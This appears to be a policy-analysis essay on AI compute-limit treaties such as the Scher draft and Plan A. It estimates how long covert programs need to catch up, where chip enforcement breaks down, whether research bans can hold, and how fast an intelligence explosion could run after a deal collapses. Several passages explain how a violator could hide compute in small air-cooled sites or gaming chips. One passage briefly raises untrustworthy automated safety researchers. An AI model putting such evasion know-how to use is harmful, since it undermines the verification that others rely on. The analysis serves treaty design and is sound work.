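| The same follower | Fixed | 1.3 | 21 |
| 1/40 of the leader's compute, no diffusion | Fixed | 2.7 | 19 |
| 1/400, with Gan's rate of diffusion | Fixed | 1.9 | 55 |
| 1/400, no diffusion | Fixed | 8.5 | 61 |
| 1/400, no diffusion | Grows 40 percent a year | 5.3 | 14 |
| 1/400, no diffusion | Doubles every six months | 2.8 | 5.4 |

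Freezing the follower's chips adds only about three months to the time it takes to reach the stopped frontier, but it lengthens the time to reach the top of the scale from four years to 21. In the first row, the follower's compute grows 256-fold over those four years. Starting from 500,000 H100e, it would pass 100 million, and no program that had to hide its chips could expand like that.

The follower's starting size explains less than one might expect. Gan describes a national program, but the fitted speed of its own research is only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. That is about 1/58, which is between the 1/40 and 1/400 used for a covert program. The follower seems strong because it learns quickly from the leader and its compute keeps doubling.

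Diffusion helps a covert program catch up to the stopped frontier, but makes almost no difference after that because there is nobody left to copy. With a fixed stock of compute 1/400 the size of the leader's, a program that can still learn from the leader at Gan's rate reaches the frontier in about two years, compared with eight and a half for one that learns nothing more.

The longest times in the table are unrealistic because no program would stay the same size for half a century. They also depend on the research elasticity. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the leader's 18 months are unchanged, the isolated program with 1/400 of the compute reaches the stopped frontier in 2.7 years and the top of the scale in 15. A decade or more is still the more believable estimate for a program that cannot get new chips.

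The shorter time needed to reach the stopped frontier is harder to estimate, because it depends on how AI improves. In Gan's equations, a follower can build on its current model. A covert program run by a country six months behind could start with a copy of that country's best model, so it would have only six months of progress to make up. The simple formula at the beginning of this section instead assumes that the program has to train each new model from scratch on its own chips, so it has to overcome the full 400-fold shortage of compute before it can match the frontier.

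Developers have made much of their recent progress by giving existing models more training, which favors the shorter estimates. But they still train larger new models, and a program with only its hidden chips could not train models that large. For a program with 500,000 H100e, a catch-up time of about two to nine years seems plausible if it can build on a strong copied model, and five to more than 20 years if it cannot.

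These estimates all concern chips that the program has already hidden. A government might instead try to use its declared data centers for secret research, or seize them openly and expel the inspectors. It would then have a national stock of compute, which Plan A allows to grow, and would be in a position much closer to that of Gan's follower. Each year of the pause would give it more compute to seize, so it could catch up faster if it waited. Waiting makes no difference if the program relies on a hidden stock that stays the same size. In the second row of the table, the follower needs 15 months to reach the frontier whether it starts cheating on the first day of the pause or two years later.

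## How long can a limit on compute hold?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 290 H100s working for 100 days at 40 percent utilization. Suppose the limit stays fixed while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. After five years, training an equally capable model would take 243 times less compute, and about one H100, which costs about $30,000 at 2025 prices, could do it in the same 100 days.

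This example needs correcting for scale and for hardware. Some of the methods behind the threefold rate save less compute in small runs, and someone evading a limit needs methods that work in ever smaller runs. Forethought estimates that efficiency would double every 13 months for a developer who never scaled up, which is a 1.9-fold gain each year. At that rate, the model would still take about 12 H100s after five years.

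Even 1.9 could be too high, because most of that gain came from the transformer, which everyone already has. It could also be too low, because developers have recently matched older models with much smaller training runs, and a few methods work best at small scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data improved models trained with little compute but not those trained with a lot.

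Better chips don't erode a limit written in FLOP or H100e, because they don't change the number of FLOP a run takes. But they shrink the building and power supply that inspectors might notice. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, the electricity for the run falls 4.2-fold a year instead of threefold. The extra savings help only a violator who can still get new chips.

The table assumes that an agreement begins in January 2029 and that every training run lasts 100 days. It gives the year in which less hardware would be enough to train a model as good as the best that 10^24 FLOP could produce in 2029.

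| Compute needed falls each year by | 16 H100e are enough | One H100e is enough | One H100's electricity is enough, with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (violator trains on leading models' output) | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 3 times (historical rate) | 2031 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 1.9 times (corrected for scale) | 2033 | 2037 | 2034 |
| 1.3 times (agreement also restricts research) | 2040 | 2050 | 2038 |

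The two middle rows are the most plausible if research continues. A violator willing to train for a year would need only 80 H100s at the start instead of 290. That would bring forward the date when one H100-equivalent is enough by about a year if algorithms improve threefold annually, and by almost five years if they improve 1.3-fold.

### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. For each task they look for a breaking point, the amount of compute below which a policy stops working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips reaches that point first.

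Cooling is much of the reason. A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Its steady load of 100 kilowatts is also hard to pick out in electricity records that cover millions of mid-size commercial customers. Small sites also employ fewer people who might talk.

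The other two tasks depend less on size. Inspectors monitor each known chip individually, so it matters less if a violation takes only a few chips. As a last resort, they can have a whole facility's power cut. New chips are easy to track because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could halt production if tracking failed. Falling compute requirements might eventually make a small secret chip factory worthwhile, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

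Their ordering seems right, but a strict limit is already past its breaking point. At about a kilowatt each, 290 H100s draw 0.3 MW, far less than satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten count the search as successful only if every facility capable of a violation is known. By that standard, the search fails on the first day of a 10^24 FLOP limit. The roughly one million chips they cannot account for would be enough for more than 3,000 simultaneous runs of 290 chips each.

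The gap between the draft treaty's compute limit and the compute needed for a dangerous model protects the treaty at first. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so they set the limit low. Suppose it would take 10^27 FLOP when the agreement begins, the level at which two of the proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would set their ban. A violator would need 290,000 H100e for 100 days, and a site that size would be very hard to conceal. The requirement would fall to 10,000 H100e in about three years if progress were threefold a year, five years if it were 1.9-fold and 13 years if it were 1.3-fold.

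Successful tracking would also help with the search. If no new chips escape tracking, inspectors have to find the hidden stock only once, and that stock slowly wears out. But a stock that loses 5 percent of its chips a year shrinks much more slowly than the compute requirement falls.

The claim that tracking itself holds up depends partly on Koopmanschap and Barten's choice to consider only specialized AI chips and exclude gaming chips and ordinary processors. Once a violation takes only a few H100e, a modest collection of gaming chips could supply the compute, and inspectors would have to track products that anyone can buy in a shop. Better ways to train over slow connections would make this happen sooner by letting a violator combine many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten mention this trend but don't estimate its speed.

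They also assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what would happen after an inspector found a violation. A government that expelled the inspectors could defeat the monitoring of known chips at any threshold.

### Keeping a rival behind, or keeping a capability from existing

A limit on compute may be meant to keep a covert program behind the declared developers, or to keep a capability, such as superintelligence, from existing anywhere. Falling compute requirements weaken the second kind of limit much more than the first.

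The ratio between a covert program and the declared developers stays the same as methods improve, as long as both sides use the better methods to keep advancing. But a limit meant to prevent a capability weakens over time. If methods improve threefold each year, the hardware needed to violate the limit falls from 290 chips to about one in five years, while the developers who obey it do not advance.

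A coalition also has fewer possible violators to watch if it only wants to keep its lead, because only a few governments could hide hundreds of thousands of chips. It has to stop everyone who could reach a capability if it wants to keep that capability from existing, and that group grows every year.

Plan A relies mostly on keeping covert programs behind. In the scenario, declared developers build AI that matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who speaks for the scenario's modelers gives a covert program about a 10 percent chance of reaching that level undetected before 2040. The commenter expects the program to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

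The same commenter gives about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a similar figure of 48 percent within ten years from the scenario's own analysis. These are guesses by people who helped design or model the plan, but they suggest that politics is much more likely than a covert program to end the deal's protection.

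The two kinds of limit differ less once the declared developers stop, because better methods then help a covert program catch up. During Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts, though, the declared developers would still have far more copies of their AI than the covert program, which might be enough to contain it if it caught up. They would not have those copies under a treaty that bans the capability outright.

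### Lowering the threshold over time

The simplest fix is to lower the limit as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall after four years to about 10^22, the level at which monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to keep the same models out of reach. The draft's allowance of 16 H100e outside monitored facilities would have to shrink at the same rate. A university laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each would have to give up one server after about eight months, and after about two and a half years it could not keep a single H100.

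Lowering the limit also doesn't reveal hidden chips. It makes smaller runs illegal, so inspectors have to find sites that are harder to see. They would also have to collect chips that people bought legally under the old rules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to get more expensive as more people become able to break the agreement.

If methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of them, and think it would be wrong to try.

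Starting with a lower limit gains some time, but little compared with the difference in compute. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set bans at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If progress is threefold a year, the lowest of these limits would hold only about six years longer than the highest, which is a thousand times larger.

Some of the margin may also disappear before an agreement begins. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after four years a developer who stayed just under the 10^24 FLOP limit could train a model that would have taken 20 times R1's compute in early 2025. The draft has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, but 29 H100s could reach that in 100 days.

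### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. They say this would normally be a bad idea, but think it necessary because capability comes from both compute and methods, so better methods could still raise capability under a limit on compute alone.

Besides the steady threefold decline in compute requirements, they worry about sudden jumps. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have plenty of warning if steady progress were making the agreement unstable, but they might have almost none before a jump. They also worry that someone will find an approach to AI outside deep learning that takes far less compute, which would defeat any limit designed around today's training runs.

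The draft would prohibit research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work, which would make them easier to monitor. Developers could use only approved methods in permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research.

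Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues point to the restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but those fields need unusual materials or equipment that inspectors can look for. Useful AI experiments can be tiny. The experiments behind the transformer used 1/250 of the compute at which monitoring would begin, and about half the innovations in Barnett's catalog could have been developed with half the chips that the draft allows without monitoring. Inspectors would rarely see such experiments and would have to rely on people to report them.

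AI agents would make this harder because a few people could direct many agents, leaving fewer people to interview. Agents already do some AI development, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement in force before AI can automate much of it, partly because automated researchers could find methods that make up for the missing hardware.

A leaky ban could still be valuable. Slowing progress from 3-fold a year to 1.3-fold would postpone the date when one H100e is enough from 2034 to 2050. But a single discovery shortens the limit by more years when progress is slower. A 7.2-fold jump takes off less than two years at the faster rate and seven and a half at the slower one. A limit that lasts for decades therefore depends on nobody finding, or nobody using, another advance like the transformer.

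Forethought thinks the case for a ban is weaker than it looks, because the 3-fold rate overstates progress at a fixed scale. If so, a hard cap on training would last longer by itself. The model by Whitfill and colleagues supports this conclusion, since slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. But they assume away the worst case for a cap, in which AI research keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Both arguments are good reasons to expect a cap to slow research, but neither is strong enough to show that a limit could last decades without restrictions on research.

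In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario, one reader proposes stricter controls, with security clearances for AI researchers and penalties for sharing methods, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons. The project replies that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the evidence for its safety. Another commenter points out that American and Chinese officials would still know about any very efficient method the researchers found. Each government could then use it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't.

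### Advancing through compute alone

Plan A allows research but tries to control which methods developers use. The consortium of governments behind the deal decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, so that most progress comes from more compute, which a covert program cannot copy. In the scenario, the declared stock of compute grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033, so a program with a fixed stock falls behind quickly.

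This depends on governments being able to slow algorithmic progress while researchers work with more and more compute. Forethought doubts that they can. Larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements more obvious. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. But methods that need the frontier's scale are less useful to a covert program, so failing to slow this kind of progress would help the declared developers more than the covert program.

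One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects governments to slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. The commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its AI "smoother" to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time American regulators raise the matter with Indian regulators, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique, and nobody thinks the matter is worth a diplomatic crisis. The commenter is much more confident that governments can control chips, factories and lithography machines.

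Publishing everything might reduce the incentive to invent new methods, since a company could not keep the profits to itself. But according to another commenter, a member of the project has agreed that any slowdown would have to come mostly from regulation, not openness.

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal collapses, all of it could go into a race. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. From this, Davidson calculates that an explosion starting in 2033 would go 25 times faster than one starting in 2030, and one starting in 2040 about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in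 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also use all the published methods that the consortium had banned.

A reader of the forum version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that compute can't remove every delay. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't speed it up. That makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but a collapse that left governments a few weeks to respond would be bad enough.

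Plan A makes the extra compute easy to destroy. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada, within reach of an American attack. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side cheats, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the cheater's data centers.

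Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a cheater's data centers would work, mainly because the injured country might not carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the injured country from responding, since it would probably lose its own data centers, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long. To keep the cheater from rebuilding quickly, the injured country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

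Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project accepts that a different version of Plan A could address the problem by mainly limiting compute instead of algorithms, and says it would also be easier to enforce. Larsen's post gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds as compute grows, the explosion would be 12 to 64 times faster in 2033 and 150 to 4,000 times faster in 2040. The 2040 range is too wide to support a conclusion much more precise than that the explosion would be much faster.

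Davidson leans toward starting with that version, in which governments stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly, though he is not sure it is safer. One drawback is that better algorithms, unlike better hardware, leak, which helps covert programs catch up. To limit this, Forethought suggests better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on the chips a covert program is likely to have. Improving AI through more compute may also be safer than improving it through better algorithms, since it lets developers use large models whose written reasoning people can still follow.

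Davidson's best argument for starting with a limit on chips is that it is easier to reverse. Governments that later decide they need more compute can build it, although this takes time, but they would find it very hard to give up compute they had already built. This argument is stronger for the first few years than for a limit that must last decades, because the leaked methods accumulate.

### Treating the limit as temporary

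Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, argues in *Introducing Plan A* for accepting that the limit will end and using the time it provides. He wants the work finished within a decade or two, by which time the deal may have collapsed or a covert program may have succeeded. Eventually, academic-grade hardware may be enough to train a dangerous model. Countries that don't trust each other could then no longer verify a deal, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

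The history of arms control gives some reason to move quickly. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander adds that delay also has risks, since AI might help prevent pandemics and other disasters. In Plan A, the declared developers therefore move fairly quickly to AI at the level of top human experts, keep it in secure data centers, and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

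If a limit on compute can't hold indefinitely, safety research has a deadline, and nobody knows how long that research will take. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would lift the restrictions only once certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. They also doubt that automated safety research would go as planned, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy. Yet they admit that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of ending the agreement with the danger that a covert program will succeed first. The restrictions could therefore end before the research is finished, even if they have no set end date.

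Whether five or ten years are worth having depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if an unrestricted intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it 100 times faster after a failed deal adds little to the danger. But if the risk without a deal is only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, a deal that let compute pile up and then collapsed could leave the world much worse off. Davidson also worries that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in chips and algorithms, which could help it win a later race.

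Much of this danger comes from what governments allow during the limit, rather than from the limit itself. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes destroying many existing AI chips and the advanced factories and lithography machines that produce them. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding and training advanced AI again might take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another. Scher and colleagues likewise think decommissioning the chips and their supply chain could lengthen a violator's path to a decade or more, but they chose to let existing chips keep running permitted AI.

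The project answers that hidden chips would matter more in such a world. A covert program with 100,000 of them would have little advantage under Plan A, where declared developers have vastly more, but might have a large one if everyone else had given up their chips. The commenter puts the chance that spies would discover the program above 70 percent, and replies that even a successful one would need to build factories and robots in plain sight before it could use its AI to dominate other countries. The need to build in plain sight is a plausible obstacle for a program meant to produce an army, but it offers much less protection against one meant to produce a pathogen or a cyberattack.
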